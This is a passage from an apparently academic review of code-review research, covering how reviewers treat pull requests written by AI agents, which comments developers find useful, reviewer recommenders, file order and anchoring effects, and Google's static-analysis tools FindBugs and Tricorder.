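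In the AIDev comparison, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2 percent on human pull requests. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much evaluation agent-written code receives, although a reviewer may give an agent an instruction after reading the code carefully.

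### Whether thin review of agents' changes leads to defects

Neither study tracked which merged changes caused defects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* makes no claim about code quality or the effectiveness of review, and recommends that future research combine records of who reviewed what with outcomes after merging. Agarwal and colleagues cite two studies of agent pull requests that projects merged without comments, but report only that code quality did not explain the lack of comments.

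The main part of Agarwal and colleagues' work is a causal model with 26 factors and 67 links between them. They built it by hand after using language models to label 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions about code review. Many of the links run through review depth, their term for the attention a reviewer gives to a change. In the model, heavier workloads reduce depth, and so does the polished look of AI-written code, which can make reviewers less careful. Shallower review then misses more defects. Distrust of AI-written code increases depth because suspicious reviewers read more closely. The model is based on practitioners' opinions, some of them from companies selling review tools, and the researchers present the links as hypotheses for others to test.

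Researchers could now run a study like McIntosh and colleagues' on agent-written code. It needs six months of changes before a release and six months of fixes after it, and agent pull requests have been common since about May 2025. But researchers would need to rethink the authorship measures. If a developer had an agent make 50 changes to a component she had never read, the records would count her as one of its major authors. This matters because having many minor authors was one of the best predictors of defects in the older data.

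The kind of change would also matter. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69 percent of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. A faulty test rarely crashes the product, so a study that combined the two could find that unreviewed agent changes cause fewer defects than reviewed ones.

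## Which reviewers give useful comments

Researchers who link reviews to post-release defects usually count reviewers and comments but don't assess whether the comments were useful. For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) asked Microsoft developers which comments were useful and used the answers to classify about 1.5 million comments. They counted a comment as useful if the developer who wrote the change thought it helped to remove defects, follow the team's conventions, solve the problem sensibly or otherwise improve the code.

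### What authors count as useful

Bosu and his colleagues began by interviewing seven developers from four projects for half an hour each. They showed each developer 20 to 25 random review comments on the developer's own recent changes. The developer rated each comment as useful, somewhat useful or not useful, and explained why. The seven developers rated 145 comments and found almost 69 percent of them useful or somewhat useful.

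Authors found most comments about functional defects useful, along with those that pointed out corner cases they hadn't considered. New team members also liked being told about the team's conventions and existing tools. Most of the "somewhat useful" comments concerned maintainability. Authors disagreed about comments on small points like indentation and typos, which some rated as useful because fixing them helps the project in the long run. The comments they found useless were mostly false alarms, praise, remarks about future work, and questions that reviewers asked only to understand the code.

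Questions score badly because authors judge which comments are useful. A question can teach the reviewer a lot without improving the change, so someone new to a codebase will look like a poor reviewer even if her questions are sensible. This measure, like the share of comments that concern defects, doesn't count problems the reviewer misses.

### Sorting 1.5 million comments

The researchers needed software to rate comments on a large scale, but 145 examples were too few to train it, so they labelled another 844 by hand, from Azure, Bing, Exchange, Office and Visual Studio. Three of them independently labelled the same 100 comments and disagreed on only three comments. They counted "somewhat useful" comments as useful, which puts a comment about a typo in the same group as one about a crash. Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers*, later studied degrees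 of usefulness in open-source code reviews.

The software was a decision tree, which classifies a comment through a series of tests. The most informative test was whether the author had edited within one line of the comment in a later version of the change. Of the comments that passed this test, 88 percent were useful, and they made up 78 percent of all useful comments. The next most informative test was the status people had given the discussion in CodeFlow. Of the comments marked "Won't Fix", 92 percent were not useful.

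Threads with a single comment were useful 88 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for longer threads, because an author who agrees with a comment often fixes the code without replying. Bacchelli and Bird's sample excluded single-comment threads, so it probably missed many useful comments.

The decision tree misclassified about 17 percent of the labelled comments in cross-validation, which tests a model on examples it wasn't trained on. The researchers also asked five developers to rate 125 comments on their own changes, and the developers found 97 useful. The tree labelled 105 as useful, including 14 of the 28 that the developers considered useless. The shares of useful comments that follow are therefore probably somewhat too high.

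Comparisons between groups of reviewers are safer if the errors fall evenly on each group, but Bosu and colleagues had no evidence either way. Code authors may comply with a senior colleague's request even when they think it is pointless. The decision tree would count that comment as useful because an edit followed, which would make experienced reviewers look better than they are.

### Experience with the file and the company

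The decision tree classified 65.5 percent of 1,496,340 comments from 190,050 reviews as useful. Across the five projects, the share ranged from 63.3 percent at Exchange to 68.6 percent at Azure. The project comment counts add up to about 45,000 fewer than the total, but they give almost the same overall share.

Reviewers' history with the files made the biggest difference. When people commented on a file they had never reviewed before, 32 to 37 percent of their comments were useful, depending on the project, compared with 65 to 71 percent for people who had reviewed the file before. The share kept rising until about the fifth review, then levelled off at between 70 and 80 percent.

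Reviewers who had edited the files before also gave a higher share of useful comments, though the effect was smaller, and ten past edits helped no more than one. The table gives the share of useful comments for reviewers with and without past edits, and for reviewers at the start and end of their first year at Microsoft.

| Project | Had not edited the files | Had edited them | New to Microsoft | After the first year |
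|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 66% | 74% | 60% | 66% |
| Bing | 60% | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Visual Studio | 66% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Office | 67% | 72% | 60% | 68% |
| Exchange | 62% | 63% | no steady trend | no steady trend |

Past editing may seem to matter less than past reviewing because many teams have newcomers review code before letting them change it. Someone who has never edited a file can therefore know it well from reviewing it several times.

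The rise over the first five reviews may not all come from learning. Code authors at Microsoft choose their reviewers and are unlikely to keep inviting someone whose comments waste their time, so the people who reach a fifth review of the same file are partly those who were good at it from the start. Bosu and colleagues compared different reviewers at different levels of experience, so their comparison can't separate the two explanations. Earlier research on inspections also suggests that individuals matter. At Lucent, who the reviewers were affected the results more than how the inspection was organised.

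Reviewers on the author's team were about as likely to write useful comments as reviewers from other teams. Teammates wrote 76 percent of the comments, but a slightly higher share of the comments from other teams were useful in all five projects. The gap was about three percentage points in Visual Studio and below 1.5 in the other projects. Bosu and his colleagues had expected teammates to do better because they know the author and care more about the team's code. Perhaps authors invite outsiders mainly when they know something relevant.

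The share of useful comments also fell as the number of files in a change rose. The researchers suspected that reviewers skim large changes and then raise false alarms or ask more questions. The drop was fairly small, with the share staying roughly between 60 and 70 percent in their graph of changes of up to 40 files. Choosing a reviewer who has reviewed the files before should therefore help more than removing a few files from the change.

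Comments were also useful more often on source code (70 percent) than on make files (53 percent), which contain the instructions for building a program. Reviewers may struggle to see what a line in a make file will affect. Eight of the 44 Google engineers whom Sadowski and colleagues surveyed said that the comments on their change weren't helpful, and the three who gave details had all made small configuration changes.

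### What developers say about familiar code

Developers know that familiarity with the code matters. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey of 873 programmers at Microsoft, 798 (91 percent) said they take longer to review files they don't know. One reason was that judging even a small change can require reading much more code. 716 respondents (82 percent) said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects. They said reviewers without that knowledge tend to comment on names and style. One respondent said that on familiar code "I can be more insistent".

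People who owned the changed files often skipped the author's description and went straight to the code. Some interviewees admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in code they didn't own. Most people probably like to think their expertise shows, but these opinions match the comment data from the same company.

Reviewers at Mozilla gave similar answers. Kononenko, Baysal and Godfrey (2016), in *Code Review Quality*, surveyed 88 core developers, who associated good review mainly with thorough feedback, the reviewer's familiarity with the code and the quality of the code itself. According to Kononenko and Baysal (2015), in *A Qualitative Exploratory Study of How OSS Developers Define Code Review Quality*, the survey went to 403 people who had each submitted or reviewed at least 15 patches in a year and weren't new to the project. About 48 percent of those who replied had more than ten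 years of software development experience.

When the researchers asked what makes a review well done, 86 people answered in their own words. Thirty-three mentioned thorough feedback, 26 mentioned understanding the patch or the codebase, 24 mentioned human factors, and only seven mentioned catching bugs. The others may have thought catching bugs was too obvious to mention, or seen it as a result of thoroughness and understanding. When asked separately about their biggest challenge in reviewing, 21 of the 55 who answered named understanding the codebase or its subject matter, and 14 named lack of time.

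Bosu's interviewees judged the comments they received as authors, while the Mozilla developers mostly described their own work as reviewers. Both groups valued knowledge of the code. The Mozilla developers were all experienced, so the survey doesn't show what newcomers want from a review.

### How software recommends a reviewer

Developers usually know whom to ask for a review within their own team. Sadowski and colleagues found that Google's developers typically need help choosing a reviewer only when they change another team's files. Reviewer recommenders score candidates on their past work with the files in the change.

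Suppose that each past edit or review of one of the files earns a point, and that the point loses half its value every 90 days:

score = sum of (1/2)^(days since the edit or review ÷ 90)

This formula is only an illustration, and companies use different ones. For example, a change might touch an invoice file and a tax file and have two candidate reviewers.

| Candidate | Past work on the two files | Points |
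|---|---|---|
| Ana | four edits to the invoice file, 360 days ago | 4 × 1/16 = 0.25 |
| Ana | one edit to the tax file, 90 days ago | 0.5 |
| Ben | one review of the invoice file, 90 days ago | 0.5 |
| Ben | two reviews of the tax file, 180 days ago | 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 |

Ben scores 1 and Ana scores 0.75, so the software suggests Ben, although Ana has done more work on the files. A recommender based only on who wrote the existing lines would pick Ana and never suggest Ben. Meta once had a recommender like that, and it suggested people who had edited the files but had since moved to other projects.

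Bosu and colleagues found that one past edit was as good as ten, which suggests the formula shouldn't give Ana's four edits to the invoice file four times as much credit as a single edit. It should probably give more credit for reviews than for edits, at least up to the fifth review.

With this formula, Ben will keep getting changes to these two files, and each review he completes will raise his score and bring him more. One way to spread the work is to divide each score by one plus the number of reviews the person already has waiting. If Ben has three waiting and Ana has one, his score falls to 0.25 and hers to 0.375, so the software suggests Ana. But a third developer who reviewed the tax file once, 90 days ago, and has nothing waiting would score 0.5 and be suggested instead, despite knowing the files least. Choosing how heavily to penalise a long queue means deciding how much expertise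 to give up for a fairer distribution of work.

In *WhoDo*, Asthana, Kumar and colleagues (2019) describe a recommender they built at Microsoft that considers reviewers' expertise and workload. Ericsson has also used a recommender of this kind. Google can use a simpler method because its software records who owns each file. For changes that anyone on a team could review, many Google teams assign reviewers in turn, allowing for holidays and how many reviews each person already has. New team members have no history for the software to use, so teams add them explicitly.

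The software company GitLab suggested reviewers at random. Its blog post *Reviewer roulette one year on* (2019) reports that developers had tended to send their work to the same people, so long-serving maintainers got more reviews and knowledge of some subjects stayed with a few individuals. GitLab says random suggestions solved this with almost no effort, but a company blog post is weak evidence, and random choice gives up some of the expertise that made comments useful at Microsoft. As a compromise, Bosu and colleagues suggested including inexperienced reviewers, so that they can learn, alongside one or two experienced ones.

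### What happened when companies used them

Researchers usually test a reviewer recommender on old changes by counting how often its top suggestions include the person who actually reviewed the change. This treats every past choice as correct, so if authors always ask the colleague at the next desk, a tool that suggests someone better scores lower than one that copies the habit. A high score also doesn't mean that anyone needs the tool, since authors who already know whom to ask gain nothing from seeing that person's name.

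Kovalenko, Tintarev and colleagues studied a reviewer recommender that developers at a company were already using. They compared its suggestions with the reviewers authors chose in more than 21,000 reviews and found no evidence that it influenced those choices. This fits with Google's experience that people rarely need help finding reviewers within their own team.

A better recommender did have an effect at Meta, where Rigby and colleagues ran a randomised experiment comparing the old one with a version that used more kinds of information. The people the new version recommended were about 14 percentage points more likely to do the review, and authors selected its suggestions 27 percent more often. Reviews didn't take significantly longer, and reviewers didn't spend significantly more or less time looking at the changes. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from authors accepting whatever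 name appears, since a suggestion counts as correct once the author accepts it. The new version also displayed its suggestions much faster, which could have led more authors to use them. Meta gave it to all its engineers in the summer of 2022.

Adding reviewers' workload as a factor in Meta's recommender had mixed results. Authors accepted less busy reviewers who had reasonable expertise, but they often passed over the top suggestion when the software had ranked that person first for having a light workload. Review times didn't change. Meta adopted this version anyway, presumably because spreading the work was worthwhile if it didn't slow anyone down.

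All these results cover only who reviewed and how long it took, so they don't show whether the suggested reviewers wrote more useful comments or caught more defects. The effect of suggesting reviewers may also vary with the kind of change. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) is about suggesting reviewers for risky changes, where an expert's time probably does the most good.

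### Knowing the repository when an agent wrote the change

Bacchelli and Bird pointed out that if the author is the only expert on some code, no other expert can review it. With an agent-written change, there may be no expert. If the developer who invoked the agent can't explain an odd-looking line or dismiss a false alarm, the reviewer has to know more about the rest of the code or spend longer learning it.

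Some review comments depend on that wider knowledge. In one project, an agent edited the documentation on evaluating tables of data, and a reviewer suggested featuring a more commonly used function, which already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* measured how common such comments are. A program extracted file and function names from each comment and looked them up in the repository as it was before the change. It counted a comment if any of those names existed outside the files the pull request changed.

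Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5 percent met this test. Coincidence probably explains only about a fifth of these matches, since looking up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size produced matches for 1.1 to 1.4 percent of comments. In a sample that people and language models checked, the program found only about 59 percent of the genuine references on agents' pull requests, and about 82 percent of its matches were correct. Adjusting for both errors puts the true share at 9 or 10 percent, but this estimate is rough because the whole sample, including comments on human-written changes, contained only 21 missed references.

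Reviewers made these comments more often in larger repositories. The odds were 1.35 times higher for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. If 5 percent of comments named outside code in a project with 300 files, about 6.6 percent would in one with 3,000. Most of the rise seems to occur below about 3,000 files, but the estimates for larger repositories are too imprecise to rule out a further increase.

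The share rose with repository size at nearly the same rate for agents' pull requests as for people's. It should have risen faster for agents if seeing only part of a large codebase makes them need more of these pointers than people who work there every day. In the main comparison, across 1,845 repositories, the agents' increase was steeper by a factor of 1.15, barely within the range that the study's plan classed as too small to matter. When the comparison covered pull requests from the same repository and month, the factor fell to 1.06, which could easily be chance. Neither result is reliable enough to show a difference specific to agents. The comparison is also harder because the program had a lower success rate on human-written pull requests, where it found only about 39 percent of references. A single researcher did the study and fixed the analysis plan after seeing estimates from an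 earlier round.

There are two reasons to be careful about what this implies for choosing reviewers. First, the person using the agent often knew the repository and may have given the agent information it would otherwise have lacked. Fifty-three percent of the comments were on pull requests that developers had opened under their own accounts, and many of those developers were owners, members or regular collaborators of the project. Second, the comments may require less inside knowledge than they seem to, because reviewers with an official role in the project named outside code no more often than other reviewers did. Anyone can search a repository for an existing function, although somebody who knows the code is more likely to think of looking.

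Agents also make it harder to identify the people who know the code. If an agent wrote Ana's four edits to the invoice file and she merged them after a glance, the recommender would still give her points for them. Her past reviews would be a better guide, provided she had read the code. Bosu and colleagues' measure of usefulness would also need rethinking, because an agent told to deal with every comment may edit the nearby lines even when the comment is a false alarm, and the decision tree would then count the comment as useful.

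## How memory, reading order and existing comments shape a review

Even a reviewer who knows the files can attend to only part of a change at a time. What she notices depends partly on how much she has to remember while she reads, which file her tool shows first, and what other people have already written about the change. Most of the evidence comes from seeded-defect experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the same review. Random assignment lets them tell what caused a difference, but the code is nearly always short.

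### What a reviewer has to remember

Working memory holds information for a short time while people carry out a task, such as a phone number they are dialling. Its capacity is limited and varies from person to person. A reviewer uses it to keep track of what one part of a change does while she reads another.

Suppose a developer changes a function so that the price it returns includes tax. The same change edits an invoice page that calls the function but still adds tax itself. Neither file looks wrong on its own, so the reviewer will notice the mistake only if she remembers the function's new behaviour when she reaches the invoice page, or goes back to check. Researchers call this a delocalised defect because finding it means comparing separate pieces of code. The number of file pairs where such a defect could occur grows quickly as a change covers more files, from three pairs for three files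 to 45 for ten.

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 participants, mostly professional developers, review one small change and two larger ones. Participants with more working-memory capacity were better at finding delocalised defects, but capacity was only weakly related to finding other kinds. Participants also did better on the small change.

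The memory result is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment, because researchers can't assign people a better memory. People with more working memory may do better because they know more about programming. Bergersen and Gustafsson found that working memory affects how well people program through their programming knowledge. Still, the link is much stronger for delocalised defects than for others, as one would expect if memory were the cause.

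Baum and his colleagues also tested a theory that putting the parts of a change in certain orders, such as with related parts together, makes reviewing more efficient. They found no substantial evidence that order affected performance or mental effort. An experiment with 50 people could easily miss a modest benefit, so the idea remains plausible but unproven.

Di Biase and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study by Uwano and others in which reviewers often read all the code once before examining any of it closely. Those who hurried this first scan took longer to find defects, and Sharif and others found the same when they repeated the study. The first reading probably shows reviewers which parts to compare later.

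### Files at the end of the list

GitHub, Gerrit and most other review tools list files alphabetically, so a reviewer sees Controller.java before Model.java even if Model.java matters more. Many reviewers follow that order. In slides for a talk at Never Work in Theory (2022), Bacchelli reported that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40 percent of their moves between files were to the next one in the list.

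*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) found that files shown later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. The study collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, of which 26,685 had at least one review comment from a person. It concentrated on pull requests with up to ten files and counted only the comment that opened each discussion, so that one long argument wouldn't distort the results. In its model of a five-file pull request, the odds of getting any comment are about a quarter lower for the last file than for the first, while being a test file halves the odds.

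The link was weaker, though still clear, in the first submitted version alone. Part of the pattern may therefore build up during the review, for example if authors revise the early files and attract further comments on them. Alphabetical order also isn't random, because a file's name often reflects what it does. An experiment can remove that problem by moving the same defect from one end of the file list to the other.

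For their experiment, Fregnan and colleagues wrote a change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and planted two defects. One was a corner case, a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement, which gave UK orders the wrong shipping cost. One group saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the other group saw the reverse. The researchers changed the order by renaming the files, so it still looked alphabetical. They analysed reviews by 106 people, most of them software developers.

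| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The paper reports that reviewers had 64 percent lower odds of finding the corner-case defect when its file was last. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who missed it. The share of people who found it was about 41 percent lower. The difference for the missing break was not statistically significant. These results don't show that position matters for only one type of defect, because both differences point the same way and the gap between them could be due to chance.

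Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers may run short of working memory or may experience attention decrement, the tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence. Declining attention seems the better explanation here, because the researchers made sure that the first and last files were unrelated, so remembering one would not have helped with the other. About three-quarters of the participants said that a defect's position had not affected whether they found it.

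The change was only about 250 lines long. The researchers expected a stronger effect in larger changes but kept this one short so that fewer people would give up. In real projects, familiarity may weaken the effect, since a reviewer who knows the code may go straight to the risky file.

*First Come First Served* suggests showing the most problematic files first, or having authors tell reviewers where to start. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) compared alphabetical order with an order based on the edits in each file. On two measures, the edit-based order was better at placing the files that reviewers commented on near the top. The advantage was clearest for Kotlin files and small for Java. These measures show only where the commented files would have appeared, not whether reviewers would have found more defects. A team with two reviewers could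 also ask one of them to start from the bottom, which takes no extra effort, though the experiment didn't test it.

### What a colleague's comment does

Most review tools show each comment to everyone as soon as somebody posts it. Psychologists have described two biases that could make this harmful. Availability bias is the tendency to rely on what comes to mind most easily, as when someone avoids flying after seeing a plane crash on the news. Anchoring bias is the tendency to stick too closely to an initial estimate when new information should change it. A reviewer who has just read about one bug might look for similar bugs and overlook other problems.

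*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested this with 85 developers, who each reviewed one of two short Java changes. Each change had three bugs, two of the same type and one of a different type. About half the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers counted how many developers found the other two bugs.

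In one change, the comment was about a missing (null) value that would crash the program. Reviewers rarely check the values passed to a function for this, because they expect the calling code to have done so. In the other, the comment was about a corner case that gave a wrong result, a kind of bug reviewers usually look for.

| Existing comment | Bug still to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
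|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Missing value | Wrong result | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | Same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Missing value | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues say the comment made reviewers 12 times more likely to find the second missing value, but that figure compares odds. The share who found it was about five times as high. Only two people found the bug without the comment, so the estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 2 to 68 times the odds. Even so, the comment clearly reminded reviewers to look for something they would otherwise have ignored.

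Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments don't distract reviewers from other bugs and that teams have no reason to hide them. The evidence for this is weaker. In the second row, 15 percentage points fewer people found the other bug when they had seen the comment. With so few participants, that could be chance or a real effect. The researchers argued that the effect would be negligible even with ten times as many people. But if the percentages stayed the same, the difference would be statistically significant, and a team would probably care about it.

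Reviewers were also poor judges of what influenced them. Half of those who saw the corner-case comment and found the matching bug said the comment had influenced them extremely, although reviewers who saw it found that bug little more often than the others. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, most people instead denied an effect that the results showed. Asking reviewers whether something biased them is therefore not a good way to find out.

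Reviewers may also follow each other's verdicts. Thongtanunam and Hassan studied tens of thousands of patches in two open-source projects and found a link between how often reviewers voted the same way as earlier reviewers and how prone the patches were to defects. This is weak evidence of copying, since other factors were more strongly linked to defects and reviewers may agree about a patch because it is obviously good or bad.

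### Telling reviewers what to look for

If a comment helps mainly by reminding reviewers to check something, a simple instruction might do the same. The best evidence comes from a security study, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), in which Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 participants code that did not safely check its input, a common cause of security holes. Many who missed the vulnerability found it after being warned that there was one, but 60 people still could not find it because they didn't know what to look for.

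Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested a weaker prompt in *Less is More* (2022), with 150 participants. Asking them to pay attention to security raised the chance of finding a vulnerability about eightfold. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the particular change, brought no significant further improvement. Any team could easily give this instruction, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would still work after a reviewer had read it 200 times, or what reviewers might overlook while concentrating on security.

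The evidence for general checklists is mixed. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether guidance reduces cognitive load, meaning how heavily a task uses working memory. Participants reviewed code in their own way, with a checklist, or with a checklist that also took them through the code step by step. The step-by-step version helped more on a simple review and the plain checklist helped more on a complex one, but the overall relationship between guidance and performance was not strong. Participants with a higher cognitive load also did better, the opposite of what the theory predicts, perhaps because they were trying harder. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, reported that the study of 70 people showed checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. That is fair for some of the tasks, but most participants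 had little or no experience of reviewing, and experienced reviewers may already follow a checklist from memory.

Reviewers can also read the tests before the code they test. In an earlier experiment by Spadini and others, people who did this found just as many defects in the main code and more defects in the tests, but fewer maintainability issues in the main code. Reading tests first therefore shifts reviewers' attention without increasing it. Reviewers often neglect tests, so this order makes sense when a change depends heavily on them.

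### Whether reviewers trust code from an agent

The limits of a reviewer's working memory and attention should apply equally when an agent wrote the change. File order probably matters about as much as before, at least in the Java projects where the typical pull request touched three files whether or not an agent was involved. Agent-written code may look different, and reviewers may trust it more or less than code written by people.

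In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, apparently the same group that answered their questions about the effort of review. Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI. About 65 percent reported less initial trust in the AI-written ones, and 11 percent reported more.

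| What respondents said | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

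If reviewers do what they say, agent-written changes will strain their working memory more. Reviewers have to hold more cases in mind when they reason through a change themselves than when they rely on tests or the author's explanation. Respondents did not report using more methods to check AI-written code, but they were more likely to inspect or run the tests and to rewrite part of the logic, and less likely to ask for clarification. They still found tests useful for investigating a change, but fewer considered them enough to approve it.

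Of the 158 respondents who said AI-written changes were harder to approve, 41 percent mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29 percent mentioned code that looked right but was wrong. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues add that passing automated checks didn't remove the distrust. The gap was widest for refactoring, which restructures code without changing its behaviour, with 146 respondents less willing to accept the AI-written version without an explanation and 21 more willing.

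The survey's design could have exaggerated these differences. Respondents always answered the question about human-written code first, on the same page as the question about AI-written code, so their first answers may have acted as an anchor or encouraged them to look for a contrast. The researchers acknowledge that the order may have mattered. The survey also measured what people said they do, and the experiments on file order and comments show that this can differ from what affects them.

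Experiments that changed only who reviewers were told had written the code have found smaller or less consistent effects. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. Telling them that a person or an AI had written it made no detectable difference, but greater complexity led them to accept more incorrect revisions. In an older experiment by Huang and others, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept changes attributed to a machine, but that machine was a repair tool that predated today's AI models.

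Tang and others (2024) asked 28 participants to check and repair AI-generated code, but told only some of them that AI had written it. Those who were told searched more, did better and reported a heavier mental workload. The others often didn't recognise the code as AI-generated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as strong evidence for labelling such code, while noting that the code samples were short.

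These results may differ because the tasks did. Singh's participants could only accept or reject one revision, so a suspicious reviewer had little room to act, while Tang's could search and rewrite. A label may therefore change how hard people look without changing a quick decision. Labelling agent-written changes seems worthwhile on this evidence, since it takes almost no effort, but it won't protect a reviewer who can't follow the code.

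### Descriptions and comments written by AI

A reviewer often reads the author's description before the code. Agarwal and colleagues cite research showing that AI-written code is more verbose than code written by people, and that its accompanying messages describe what changed better than they explain why. A long description of what changed could anchor the reviewer. If it says that the change handles empty invoices and late payments, the reviewer may check those two cases and never think about refunds. SmartBear's analysts faced the same question of whether an author's comments narrow what reviewers look for when Cisco's reviewers found almost no defects in changes that the authors had annotated.

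This risk is a conjecture, because none of the experiments described here varied the description. The survey suggests that reviewers may already be adjusting. Respondents ranked eight activities from most to least time-consuming. Understanding the description fell from an average rank of 3.0 for human-written changes to 4.0 for AI-written ones, while running the code rose from 6.0 to 4.9. Reviewers who spend less time on the description are less likely to absorb its assumptions, but they may also miss what the change is supposed to do.

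The evidence is better on AI review comments that a person reads before starting. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review. They judged most of the issues in the generated reviews valid. But those who had one concentrated on the places it mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. They reported more minor issues than those without one, but not a larger number of serious ones. They also saved no time and were no more confident in their reviews.

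This looks more like anchoring than anything in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues. The difference may be that a list of issues covering the whole program can look like a finished review, while a single remark from a colleague doesn't suggest that anyone has checked the rest. The experiment with the lists dates from 2024, and better models should find more of the serious defects. They could also make reviewers more willing to rely on the list, which would matter most for the defects the model still misses.

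Reviewers also have to read many AI suggestions that the project will never use. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that projects adopted 16.6 percent of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for people's suggestions. An unused suggestion isn't necessarily wrong, since the author may have fixed the problem differently. But a reviewer still has to read it and decide whether it matters, while remembering the code she was checking.

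One remedy is to hide the AI comments until the reviewer has read the change once. Spadini and colleagues considered hiding reviewers' comments from one another, as scientific journals do, but rejected the idea partly because several people would waste time finding the same bugs. With AI comments, the reviewer would similarly spend time finding defects that the model had already found. The extra time is probably worth it for a change to a payment system, where one serious defect that the model missed could cost far more than the reviewer's time, but probably not for a change to a page's layout.

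## Automated checks shown inside the review

Static analysis tools look for faults in a program's code without running it. The simplest, called linters, check style and flag suspicious patterns, such as a variable that nothing uses. More elaborate tools trace how a value passes from one part of the program to another. Both kinds check the last file as thoroughly as the first, so they can take over some of a reviewer's work. But developers ignore many of the tools' warnings, and whether they act on a warning depends partly on when and where they see it.

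Some faults are easier for a tool to catch than for a human reviewer. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes a line of Java that mixes the two halves of a 64-bit number to compute a hash, a short code that programs use to look things up quickly. If a developer later shrinks the number to 32 bits, the program still compiles, but the mixing step always gives zero. A reviewer who reads only the edited lines won't see the fault, because the hash line hasn't changed. Google's engineers fixed 31 cases of this bug when they introduced a check for it.

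### Warnings that developers ignored

Google tried three times to get its developers to use FindBugs, a tool that looks for likely bugs in Java programs. In 2006, it began running FindBugs every night on all its code and listing the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few developers visited the dashboard, which wasn't part of their normal work and mixed old warnings with new ones.

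A small team then sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. During a company-wide week of bug fixing in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44 percent of the warnings but fixed only 16 percent, because many of the bugs, though real, were not worth fixing.

The third attempt posted the warnings as comments in code reviews. Developers lost confidence in the tool because too many warnings were useless to them. Each developer could also filter the warnings, so colleagues saw different results for the same code. Google dropped this system in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2014 only 35 developers were running FindBugs themselves, and 20 of those ran it just once. Google's later, successful system also shows its warnings during review,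 so placement alone can't explain why it worked.

Google shows some warnings even earlier, when a developer compiles the code. These stop the program from building, so Google allows them only for faults that affect correctness and are easy to fix, and only from checks that never raise false alarms. In surveys, developers considered 74 percent of the issues flagged during compilation real problems, compared with 21 percent of those found in existing code. Testing and review have usually removed the serious faults from older code, so what remains tends to matter less.

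### How Tricorder works

Tricorder is the system that posts automatic comments in Critique, Google's review tool. It handles each change in several steps:

1. When the author uploads a version of a change, Tricorder runs the analysers that need only the edited files, such as a check for overlong lines.
2. It works out which programs the change affects and runs the analysers that need this list. One warns the author if the change affects a large part of Google's code.
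3. It builds the programs that the change directly affects and runs the analysers that need information from the compiler.
4. It posts the results as comments, by default mostly on changed lines. Even the slowest analysers finish within a few minutes.
5. A reviewer who agrees with a comment can click "Please fix", which asks the author to deal with it. If the comment includes a suggested fix, the author can apply it from the review tool.
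6. An author or reviewer who dislikes a comment can click "Not useful" and report the problem to the team that owns the analyser.

Google uses the clicks to calculate a score for each analyser:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix")

When an analyser's "not useful" rate reaches 10 percent, it goes on probation and its author must show progress in improving it. Above 25 percent, the Tricorder team may switch it off immediately, although the team usually works with the author instead. One analyser that checked documentation got under the 10 percent limit, then became much less popular after someone introduced a bug. Its author used the click records and bug reports to find the cause.

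| | 2014–2015 | January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
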